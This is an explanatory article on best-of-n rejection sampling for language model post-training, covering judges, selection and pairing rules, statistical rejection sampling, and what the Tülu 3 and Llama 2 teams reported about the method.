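# Best-of-n rejection sampling for language model post-training: when it pays off, and why the judge and the original response matter

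## What is best-of-n rejection sampling, and what is it for?

Best-of-n rejection sampling is a way to make training data for a language model, usually from the model's own responses. For each prompt, the developer has the model write n responses, ranks them with an automatic judge, and trains the model on the top-ranked one. The idea is that a model that gives a very good answer one time in ten can learn to give one much more often. Developers use the method after a model's initial training, alongside several other techniques that are described in similar terms and sometimes have the same name.

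### The training around it

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B completed the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continued with fragments about Jeb Bush, online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which other developers built on the same base model, named Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped. The difference comes from post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining.

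Post-training today typically combines three methods, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes in the order developers tend to apply them. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts, each with a response, and trains the model to assign a higher probability to every token of that response. The model learns to imitate the dataset's responses, good or bad, so its quality depends heavily on who or what wrote them. The original response is the one the dataset already pairs with a prompt, whether a person or another model wrote it.

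Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. DPO makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures the change in each response's probability against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, which discourages the model from drifting far from that copy.

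In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses during training. Each response receives a numerical reward, an update makes high-reward responses more probable, and the updated model generates the next batch. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind, samples a group of responses to the same question and scores each by how its reward compares with the others'. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the language model being trained.

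Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran all three methods in this order in *Tülu 3* and published their data, code and recipe, which commercial developers rarely do. Best-of-n rejection sampling supplies data for such a sequence, either single responses for supervised fine-tuning or pairs for DPO, and a developer can run it early, late or repeatedly.

### Reward models, LLM judges and verifiers

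Developers use an automatic judge to rank the n responses, called candidates, because people could not rank them at the scale of hundreds of thousands of prompts.

One kind of judge is a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To train one, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries of the same text and recorded which they preferred. Writing r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, the training minimizes

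−log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_other) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under this formula, if one response scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts that a human labeler will prefer it with probability σ(1), or about 73%. A lead of three points corresponds to 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

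The other kind is an LLM judge, a language model that a developer prompts or trains to assess responses in words. It can grade each candidate alone (pointwise) or compare two at a time (pairwise). The judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) worked pointwise, giving marks from 0 to 9. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, describes a pairwise judge that compares every pair of the n candidates against a checklist that includes factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. The comparisons are then combined into a ranking. The number of comparisons rises from six with four candidates to 120 with sixteen.

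A verifier is a program that checks an answer, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or by running tests on code. It is simpler than a reward model or an LLM judge because it doesn't need to model human taste. But most everyday requests have no answer that a program could check, so for those a developer has to rely on a reward model or an LLM judge and accept its errors.

### One prompt through the loop

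Lambert uses the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to show how much answers can vary. Suppose the policy writes four candidate responses to this prompt and a reward model scores them. The responses and scores here are invented.

| Candidate | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two sentences: regular bedtime, no late caffeine, a dark and quiet room | 1.1 |
| B | The same advice, plus a fixed wake time, morning light, what to do when lying awake, and when to see a doctor | 1.9 |
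| C | Three paragraphs on why sleep matters, with hardly any advice | 0.2 |
| D | A recommendation to drink a glass of wine before bed | −1.1 |

The developer keeps B and pairs it with the prompt as a training example. Repeating this for every other prompt produces a dataset with one winning response per prompt. The developer then runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on that dataset, with the same loss function used for human-written responses. This last step is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

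The policy wrote candidate B itself, so training on B only changes how often the policy produces such answers. Any new information comes from the judge, so the judge's errors carry over into the model. The reward model's scores imply that B beats A with probability σ(0.8), or about 69%, so the choice between these two good candidates was far less certain than the choice between B and D. A judge that favors headings and bullet points might have picked whichever response had the most of them, and fine-tuning would then have taught the policy to produce more.

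So far A, C and D have gone unused. If the policy often recommends wine, training on B alone never penalizes that, and the recommendations become rarer only to the extent that better answers replace them. A developer can get more from the same candidates by training with DPO on a preference pair, with B as the chosen response and D as the rejected one. *RS-DPO* (2024), which compared several ways of using sampled candidates, attributes the weak results of training on the top response partly to ignoring the others.

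The loop can then start again with the improved model. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers trained successive versions of a chat model by sampling answers from the latest version, scoring them with the best reward model available, and training the next version to imitate the top answer to each prompt. *WHALE* (2026) uses a much shorter cycle. A frozen copy of the model makes several attempts at each task in a batch, a verifier accepts some of them, and the model trains only on those. Repeating the loop keeps the training data close to on-policy, meaning written by the current version of the model itself.

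The model being trained can be different from the one that wrote the candidates. Meta sampled only from its largest Llama 2 chat model, the 70-billion-parameter one, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on the results. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which presents a model for agents that act in the physical world, first improved a policy with reinforcement learning and then sampled four candidates per query from that policy. It filtered these to about a million examples of worked reasoning and used them to train a fresh model from the pretraining checkpoint.

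If the sleep question came from an existing dataset, it came with an original response, which the loop as described doesn't use. The developer could add that response as a fifth candidate for the judge to evaluate.

### Three procedures with overlapping names

Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods in preference fine-tuning", and the terminology adds to the confusion. The name is much older than language models. In 1951 John von Neumann, in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, described how to obtain one kind of random number by generating another kind and discarding some of them. His simplest case extracts a fair coin toss from a biased coin. You toss the coin twice, reject both results and start over if they agree, and otherwise take the first. Heads followed by tails has the same probability as tails followed by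 heads, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of heads, so the outcome is exactly fair whatever the bias.

In its general form, rejection sampling produces samples from a target distribution q using draws from another distribution p. It requires a constant M such that q(y) ≤ M·p(y) for every y. The sampler draws y from p, accepts it with probability q(y) / (M·p(y)), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The accepted samples follow q exactly.

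Best-of-n selection draws a fixed number of responses and keeps the highest-ranked one, with no such target or guarantee. Whether a response is kept depends on the others drawn, so a mediocre one can win if the rest are worse. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that many papers, including Meta's Llama 2 paper, nevertheless call this rejection sampling.

With a verifier, the two procedures can coincide. Suppose the target is the policy's own distribution restricted to correct answers, and let Z be the share of its responses that are correct. Then q(y) = p(y)/Z for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and setting M = 1/Z makes the acceptance probability 1 for every correct response and 0 for every wrong one. Keeping all the correct answers is therefore rejection sampling in von Neumann's sense, a connection that *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient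 Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) draws for mathematical reasoning. It also notes the drawback that hard problems can require many draws. If the policy solves a problem one time in fifty, a correct answer takes fifty draws on average, whereas a judge that only ranks candidates always picks one, right or wrong.

People also confuse when the selection happens, which has more practical consequences. The practice came out of work at OpenAI, where Stiennon and colleagues used a reward model in 2020 to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries of a text. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues applied the same procedure in *WebGPT* (2021) to a model that answers questions using a web browser, and called it "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)".

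In both projects, the selection took place at answer time. WebGPT drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and returned the one with the highest reward model score. Human evaluators preferred the best of 64 to the same model's ordinary answer 68% of the time. This improvement required no further training, but because the model itself was unchanged, each new question meant generating and scoring another 64 answers, and the advantage disappeared without the reward model.

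The Llama 2 researchers said they went "one step further" by updating the model on the selected outputs. From here on, "best-of-n rejection sampling" refers to this training-time procedure. The developer generates the extra candidates once, and afterwards the model answers each question with a single response and no judge. The benefit is less certain, however, because the fine-tuned model has to reproduce the quality of the winning responses without a judge, and it may keep much of the advantage or little. WebGPT's 68% comes from a setup in which a judge selected every answer, so results like it are at best indirect evidence about training.

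A developer considering the method therefore has to ask whether the gain justifies the extra computation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives a modest example in which sampling ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts means generating a million responses to get 100,000 training examples. The developer also has to ask whether the available judges can tell the best candidate from a merely good one, as in the choice between A and B, and whether the original response should compete with the new candidates. Lambert and colleagues reported discouraging experience with both computation and judges, and a clear preference for keeping the original response, but theirs was one project that used the models and judges of late 2024.

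## How do ranked candidates become training data?

The sleep example began with four scored candidates. To produce them, a developer has to choose the prompts, decide how much the candidates should vary and pick a way of ranking them. The developer also has to choose a rule for turning the ranking into single responses or preference pairs. These choices affect what the model learns even when the policy and the judge stay the same.

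### Prompts, sampling and scores

The simplest source of prompts is the dataset from the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage, although Lambert warns that reusing every prompt can cause some overfitting. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), LLM-jp, an organization that develops Japanese and English language models, drew most prompts at random from its fine-tuning data and added one new set of safety-related instructions. The choice of prompts also depends on the judge, because a reward model is less reliable on kinds of prompt that were missing from its training. For this reason, *RS-DPO*, a paper by Amazon researchers, uses prompts from preference datasets of the kind used to train its reward models.

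The policy then writes n candidates for each prompt. How much they differ depends mainly on the sampling temperature T. At each step the model gives every possible next token i a raw score z_i, and the sampler picks token i with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T). When T is close to zero, the sampler almost always takes the highest-scoring token, so the candidates are nearly identical and the judge cannot usefully rank them. A high T produces more variety but also more mistakes. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range. He also reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 candidates or more per prompt, and that too few make the training biased or noisy. LLM-jp used only four, at a temperature of 1.0.

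Some developers remove duplicates at this stage, since a rule that keeps more than one candidate could otherwise keep several copies of the same answer. The judge then scores the remaining candidates, producing a table of scores with a row for each prompt and a column for each candidate.

### Best per prompt or best overall

Lambert illustrates the next step with five prompts and four candidates each.

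| Prompt | Cand. 1 | Cand. 2 | Cand. 3 | Cand. 4 | Best per prompt keeps | Top 5 overall keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | nothing |

The usual rule keeps the highest-scoring response in each row. The alternative pools all twenty responses and keeps the K highest, here with K = 5. Both rules yield five training examples, but pooling selects two responses to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, so the model doesn't train on prompt 5. Pooling raises the average score of the selected responses only from 0.76 to 0.78.

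Pooling favors easy prompts because even a second-best answer to an easy prompt can outscore the best answer to a hard one. The policy therefore trains most on what it already does well. A reward model also learns only from score differences within a prompt, so its training doesn't ensure that a 0.7 means the same thing on two different prompts. Prompt 5's scores may be low because the prompt is hard, or because the reward model gives low scores to any answer on that subject.

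Choosing the best candidate for each prompt avoids comparing candidates across prompts, but it keeps one even when they are all bad. To address this, LLM-jp dropped any prompt whose best candidate scored 6 or less for helpfulness on an LLM judge's 1-to-10 scale.

The code that accompanies Lambert's book uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and pairs each selection rule with a control that picks responses at random. If a model trained on the selected responses does no better than one trained on the random picks, the scores or the candidates carry no useful signal. Without the control, a developer could easily credit the judge with a gain that came from the extra fine-tuning.

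### Ranking the candidates

A pointwise judge makes n assessments per prompt and fills in the table directly. But an LLM judge that grades in whole numbers will often give several candidates the same grade. LLM-jp broke ties for first place with a seeded random draw. When several candidates tied for last, it kept at most two of them as rejected responses.

A developer using a pairwise judge must decide which candidates to compare. A round-robin compares every pair, which takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons for n candidates, and ranks the candidates by their share of wins. A knockout tournament eliminates the loser of each comparison and finds a winner after n−1 comparisons. For 64 candidates, a round-robin takes 2,016 comparisons and a knockout takes 63. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a knockout because it needs fewer comparisons.

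A judge's mistake does more harm in a knockout than in a round-robin. The best of 64 candidates has to win six rounds, and if the judge gets each of those comparisons right 90% of the time, the best candidate wins the knockout only 53% of the time. In a round-robin, one wrong judgment affects only one of its 63 results. A knockout also leaves most of the order undetermined, which matters if the developer wants the worst candidate as well as the best.

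Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, got scores from a pairwise judge in another way. They compared each candidate y with one fixed response to the same prompt, drawn at random from the policy. If the judge assigns probability p to y being better, the score of y is log(p / (1 − p)). This formula reverses the one that turns a difference in reward scores into a preference probability. The method needs only about one comparison per candidate.

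Pairwise judges can also favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, which doubles the number of judge calls. Liu and colleagues addressed the problem by randomly swapping the order of the responses in the judge's training data.

Ties are another problem for DPO because its loss function needs a winner and a loser, so developers commonly discard tied pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes variants of DPO that assign a probability to a tie as well as to a win for either side. In translation and summarization experiments, training on tied pairs lowered the performance of ordinary DPO but not that of the variants.

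### From scores to preference pairs

To train with DPO, a developer needs a rule for choosing pairs from the ranked candidates. The simplest is best against worst, which takes the highest-scoring candidate as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. Best against random keeps the same chosen response and draws the rejected one from the rest. The *RS-DPO* researchers proposed keeping every pair with a large enough gap in score. For candidates with scores r_i and r_j, their rule accepts the pair if

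σ( (r_i − r_j) / τ ) > η,

where η is a threshold and τ a scaling factor. With τ = 1 and η = 0.85, the scores have to differ by at least 1.73 points. In the sleep example, where A, B, C and D scored 1.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −1.1, this gives two pairs, B over D and A over D. Lowering η to 0.80 adds B over C.

The researchers compared these rules by training Llama 2 7B on about 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and 12,193 questions from the WebGPT dataset, with 16 candidates per prompt. For the dialogues, they used a reward model trained on a broad mix of preference data. For the WebGPT results shown here, they used one trained only on WebGPT data. GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's answer.

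| Training data | Dialogues: MT-Bench | Dialogues: AlpacaEval | Questions: MT-Bench | Questions: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.12 | 60.2% | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Winner only, supervised fine-tuning | 4.84 | 60.2% | 5.15 | 68.2% |
| Dataset's existing pairs, DPO | 5.26 | 65.3% | 5.14 | 65.6% |
| Best against random, DPO | 5.07 | 70.0% | 5.04 | 69.9% |
| Best against worst, DPO | 5.34 | 72.5% | 5.24 | 69.2% |
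| All pairs above 0.85, DPO | 5.49 | 74.2% | 5.24 | 72.3% |

On the dialogues, fine-tuning on only the winner did not improve the AlpacaEval score and lowered the MT-Bench score. Training on the best response against the worst, drawn from the same candidates, raised the AlpacaEval score by 12 points. The researchers attribute the poor results of winner-only training to overfitting as well as to the unused candidates. On the questions, though, the two methods were only a point apart, so the weakness of winner-only training depended partly on the dataset.

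The differences among the pair-building rules are harder to interpret. AlpacaEval used 300 questions here, so each win rate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, and the threshold rule's lead over the best-against-worst rule could be chance. The threshold rule also supplied three times as many training pairs in the dialogue experiment, although it kept its lead on MT-Bench after the researchers cut its dataset to the same size. The best threshold also varied between experiments. Lowering η from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 79.7% in the dialogue experiment, but lowered it from 74.9% to 67.6% in the question experiment, which used the broader reward model.

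A threshold that suits one reward model may not suit another, because reward models spread their scores differently. At a threshold of 0.85, the broader reward model produced 33,755 pairs from the WebGPT questions, and the narrower one produced 11,458. These results come from a small model that is now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how large the gaps would be today.

LLM-jp's recipe pairs the best answer with the worst and requires a minimum gap between their grades, which was 2 points for helpfulness. The developers also dropped any pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model would not learn to prefer a certain length. These filters left 154,561 pairs for their 8-billion-parameter model. From one set of Japanese math problems, that model produced 2,251 pairs when it reasoned briefly and 478 when it reasoned at length,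 probably because the longer reasoning led to similar grades for all four answers.

When the judge only marks responses right or wrong, the developer pairs a right one with a wrong one. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to check from screenshots whether an action on a computer interface has worked. It sampled five verdicts for each of 880 actions, removed duplicates, and allowed at most two rejected responses per action. This gave 559 pairs, so at least 321 actions contributed none. An action yields no pair when its sampled verdicts are all right or all wrong. Because the method ignores the reasoning behind a verdict, a chosen response may also give a bad explanation for a correct verdict.

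### Statistical rejection sampling

A developer who always keeps the top-scoring candidate relies heavily on the judge. Liu and colleagues wanted to relax this and returned to rejection sampling in von Neumann's sense. Their method is called RSO, short for statistical rejection sampling optimization. The target distribution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where π is the current policy. This is the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning that rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the starting policy, with β setting the strength of the penalty.

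In von Neumann's acceptance probability, q(y) / (M·p(y)), q is now π* and p is π, so the ratio q/p is exp(r/β) divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. M is the largest value of that ratio, which belongs to the response with the highest score, r_max. The constant cancels, and the acceptance probability becomes

exp( (r(x, y) − r_max) / β ).

With β = 0.5, the four sleep answers have acceptance probabilities of 100% for B, 20% for A, 3% for C and 0.2% for D. With β = 5, even D, which recommends wine, is accepted 55% of the time. A developer with little confidence in the judge would choose a larger β.

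After each pass, the algorithm sets accepted candidates aside, recalculates r_max among the rest and repeats until it has enough. As β approaches zero, each pass accepts only the highest-scoring candidate left, so k passes produce the top k of n. Liu and colleagues therefore describe ordinary top-k-of-n selection as a special case of their method. This holds for the procedure, but in practice the match to the target distribution is only approximate, because the true r_max is unknown and the algorithm uses the highest score among the sampled candidates instead. The match is guaranteed to be exact only as the number of candidates goes to infinity.

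In the experiments, the policy generated 64 candidates per prompt, the acceptance rule reduced them to eight, and the judge labeled pairs of these for DPO. A separate LLM judge then compared the trained model's outputs with the dataset's reference texts. On summaries of Reddit posts, the model won 71.9% of comparisons, versus 69.0% with pairs of ordinary samples, 67.7% with existing human-labeled pairs and 53.8% with supervised fine-tuning on the winner alone. On dialogues, it won 41.0%, versus 39.6% with ordinary samples, 24.0% with human-labeled pairs and 25.0% with supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all of the improvement over human-labeled pairs on dialogues therefore came from having the policy generate new pairs.

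Part of the remaining advantage came from the larger pool. When Liu and colleagues skipped the acceptance rule and ran a knockout tournament among all 64 summaries, using every match as a training pair, they reached 71.1%. Including some lower-scoring candidates still helped somewhat. They tried four values of β, and 0.5 beat 0, which corresponds to top-k selection, even though win rates were measured by the same judge that had selected the candidates. *Ada-RS* (2026) extends the idea to whole pairs, accepting or rejecting them with probabilities that depend on their rewards, to train models to reason at length only when it helps.

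### Using the best and worst to train the judge

The same candidates can also improve the reward model. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a first judge on half of a human preference dataset, then used it to find the best and worst of 64 responses to each prompt in the other half. The judge compared two responses at a time, so they picked the best and worst through a two-way tournament. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mixture of the human pairs and these synthetic best-and-worst pairs.

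Pairing the best and worst candidates should produce fewer wrong labels than pairing random ones, because a judge is more likely to order two responses correctly when they are far apart in quality. On Reddit summaries, the new reward model agreed with held-out human preferences 72.5% of the time, compared with 70.9% for a reward model trained on only the first half of the human data and 71.6% for one trained on all of it. For harmlessness in dialogues, adding the synthetic pairs raised agreement from about 70% to 72%, as did adding the second half of the human data.

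These gains are small, and the method can't correct a consistent bias in the first judge. If that judge scores long answers higher, the best and worst of 64 responses will tend to differ greatly in length, and the new reward model will learn that bias from especially clear examples.

### Which response should be the rejected one?

When the best candidate is paired with the worst, drawing more candidates makes the chosen response better and the rejected one worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of candidates from 5 to 200 and found that the trained models did not reliably improve and often got worse.

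To find out why, they treated the 200 scores for each prompt as roughly a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They picked the responses with the highest and lowest scores and those closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. They then built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven responses and trained four models on each dataset. The best pairings generally used the highest-scoring response or the one near μ + 2σ as the chosen response, and the one near μ − 2σ as the rejected response. Llama 3 8B Instruct trained on pairs of μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ reached 48.2% on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length, about three points more than when trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Pairs with similar scores worked badly, and pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ gave 34.6%. Pairing the highest score with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but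 not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

Their practical rule is to take the highest-scoring of all n candidates as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring of five random ones as the rejected response. They describe the latter as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but it is a loose one, because the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With 400 candidates, the rule achieved 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best candidate with the worst. However, the earlier study whose setup they followed had reported 48.2% from pairing best with worst among just five candidates. The new rule made it safe to draw more candidates, but drawing hundreds raised the result by only about one point over that earlier study.

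Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the rejected response matters much less than the chosen one. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β),

where π_ref is the frozen copy of the model and β now controls how closely DPO keeps to it. When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from π_ref itself, the right-hand side reduces to π_w, and the model simply learns to write like the chosen responses. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones had little effect. They point to *RS-DPO* as earlier evidence. Its AlpacaEval results fit, since best against worst and best against random came out close together, but on MT-Bench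 the random choice did worse on both datasets.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, found that it can matter which model wrote the rejected responses, even when all of them are wrong. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using correct answers from a stronger model as the chosen responses and varying only which model wrote the wrong ones. For programming, wrong answers from smaller models worked better than the trained model's own in all 18 combinations they tried. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 3.1 points higher on programming and 1.9 higher on mathematics when the rejected responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model than when they were its own.

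Cai and colleagues' explanation is that a model's own failures are often near misses. If a task asks for the largest number in a list, a program that returns that number or zero, whichever is greater, is nearly right, and making it less probable teaches the model little. To test this, they took eight wrong programs per task from a single small model and compared those to which the trained model assigned low probability with those to which it assigned high probability. They matched the programs for length and for the share of tests passed. Using the low-probability programs gave the better result, 63.1% against 61.9%. Since a stronger model wrote the chosen answers, the finding may not carry over to best-of-n, where both responses usually come from the policy.

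More elaborate selection can also take longer without improving results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had models generate responses during DPO training and compared two ways of choosing which pairs to send to the judge. One chose pairs at random. The other chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs with a large gap in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. The second method took about 20 times as long per training cycle and did not consistently improve win rate. It did help with Gemma 2B, the most fragile model tested, where some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities. The paper tested only this one alternative to random choice, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

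## What have model developers reported about it?

Meta used best-of-n rejection sampling in the post-training of both Llama 2 and Llama 3. The Tülu 3 team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, tried it a few months after Llama 3 came out and left it out of their recipe. Neither group published a comparison of the same model trained with and without it, but their reports show that they ran it under very different conditions.

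### The Tülu 3 trial

Lambert and colleagues give the trial two paragraphs in a part of their report about ideas left out of the final recipe. The procedure starts with a model trained on an initial mix of SFT and preference data. This model writes n responses to every SFT prompt, and a reward model or LLM judge ranks them together with the original response. The top-ranked response becomes the SFT response for that prompt, and the others can supply preference pairs. The developer then reruns the whole post-training pipeline on the new data and repeats the cycle until performance stops improving.

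The developers reported that the gains from rejection sampling were "minimal for the amount of compute required". They found that strong judges were "vital" and that publicly available models could struggle to choose the best candidate. Rejection sampling also worked much better when the judge could choose the original response than when it had to choose among new responses only.

The passage doesn't include the value of n, the number of rounds, the names of the judges or any benchmark scores. The team calls its remark about judges qualitative, so it may be based on reading the judges' choices rather than measuring their accuracy. In its remark about original responses, the team reports that one version of rejection sampling beat another, but not by how much either beat the ordinary SFT dataset. If the minimal gains came from the better version, the version without original responses may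 have made the model worse than no rejection sampling.

The team generally kept a prompt's existing response if a person or a frontier model such as GPT-4o had written it. From WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, they used only the part that GPT-4 had answered. If a response was missing or came from a weaker model, they had GPT-4o write a new one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to about 35,000 programming problems. The policy's candidates were therefore often compared with original responses from the strongest commercial models of the time, which probably helps explain why discarding those responses did harm.

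The trial took a lot of compute because the final SFT mix had 939,344 prompts. Even ten candidates per prompt would mean generating and judging 9.4 million responses in each round. The team also tried online DPO, in which the policy trains on freshly judged pairs of its own answers. For math, it brought little or no improvement on GSM8K and lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition problems.

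### What Tülu 3 used instead

The recipe that Lambert and colleagues adopted still selects the best of several candidates, but only once, and the candidates come from different models. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of open and commercial ones, and each model wrote a response. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. For some prompts, they made sure one response came from the Tülu 3 SFT model.

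This produced 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. DPO on these pairs raised the smaller model's average over twelve benchmarks from 60.6 to 64.7, and the larger model's from 72.6 to 76.2. The reinforcement learning stage that followed added 0.4 points to the smaller model's average and nothing to the larger model's. A rejection-sampling loop added after this pipeline would have had to improve on a model already trained on several hundred thousand judged pairs.

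Lambert and colleagues measured how much the judge mattered in this pipeline by having five LLM judges label the same 10,000 prompts and responses, then training a model with DPO on each set of labels. The models' average scores were 57.3 with GPT-4o, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these differences may be noise, because retraining the 8-billion-parameter SFT model with five different random seeds moved its average by up to 0.3 points.

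This result is hard to reconcile with the remark that strong judges are vital. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, came within 0.1 points of GPT-4o as a judge. One possible explanation is that the judge comparison was an easier task. Its responses came from models of different sizes and families, and many of the differences between them were probably easy to see. In the rejection-sampling trial, most candidates came from one model, so the best and second-best may have been nearly the same. Training on only 10,000 prompts may also have limited how much the model could change, whichever judge was used.

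Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 agreed with human annotators on 80.7% of the pairs where they rated one response significantly better. On pairs where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure, it agreed 54.7% of the time, little better than chance. Such a judge could work well on responses from four different models but be unreliable at picking the best of twenty from one model, since those may differ less.

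Three other experiments by the Tülu 3 team bear on the rejection-sampling trial. The first compared three sets of response pairs for the same prompts. In one set, other models wrote both responses. In another, the SFT model always wrote one of the two. The third mixed both kinds of pairs. Including the SFT model's own responses improved the average score, which supports one premise of rejection sampling, that a model benefits from feedback on its own writing. But every pair also included a response from another model, so the experiment didn't test training on the SFT model's responses alone.

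The second concerned prompts. In UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset with four responses to each prompt, the team formed more pairs from the same responses, increasing the total from 64,000 to 383,000. The average score hardly changed, whereas adding new prompts produced clear gains. Prompts the team had not used for SFT also worked slightly better than those it had. The team reused the SFT prompts in the rejection-sampling trial, so the same limit may have applied there.

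In the third experiment, the team generated more than 66,000 preference pairs for prompts with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs. For each pair, a program checked whether the chosen response, which GPT-4o had rated highest of four candidates, met the constraints. Only about 26,000 did, so roughly 60% broke an explicit instruction. GPT-4o may have overlooked a candidate that complied, or none of the four may have done so. Adding the verified pairs to the training data raised the score on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions, by only one point and slightly lowered the overall average. The team used the unfiltered pairs in the final recipe.

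### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's work on Llama 2 began with much weaker reference answers. Its researchers collected 27,540 SFT examples, then compared 180 human-written responses with the fine-tuned model's and found that the model's were often competitive. The researchers concluded that annotators' time was better spent comparing responses than writing them, and the comparisons gave them the data for their own judges.

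The annotators wrote prompts and chose between two responses from different versions of the model, producing 1,418,091 comparisons in total. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety on these comparisons and on public preference data. Meta collected new comparisons every week, including responses from the latest models, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the policy starts to write differently. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4 and 52.8% and 53.8% for two publicly available reward models. Meta's model had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data, but a developer with only the public reward models would have been choosing almost at random on these prompts.

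Meta's researchers repeated the best-of-n loop over several months to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Their report doesn't give the number of candidates per prompt. Until the fourth version, they used only rejection sampling after SFT. They then added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran PPO on the model produced by rejection sampling, then sampled again.

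*Llama 2* supports the method with a chart of the highest and median reward among up to 100 responses per prompt. The gap between the two widens as the number of responses grows, and Meta's researchers interpret it as the potential gain from training on the best response. But the scores come from the same reward model that selects the responses, so the chart cannot show how much better the selected responses are. The researchers also found that the best sampling temperature changed during training. For a model already trained with RLHF, rewards from sampling 10 to 100 responses were highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, well above the range that Lambert describes as common.

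Repeating the loop also made the models lose some abilities, even as they improved overall. Up to the third version, each model trained only on responses from its immediate predecessor, and RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme. In response, Meta's researchers added the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training data. They report a considerable improvement but give no figures. Tülu 3's use of original responses is similar, since both methods keep good older answers that the newest model might not produce.

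Meta tracked each version's win rate against ChatGPT, which rose over successive rounds. However, each round also added new comparisons, better reward models and more prompts, so the increase doesn't show how much selection contributed.

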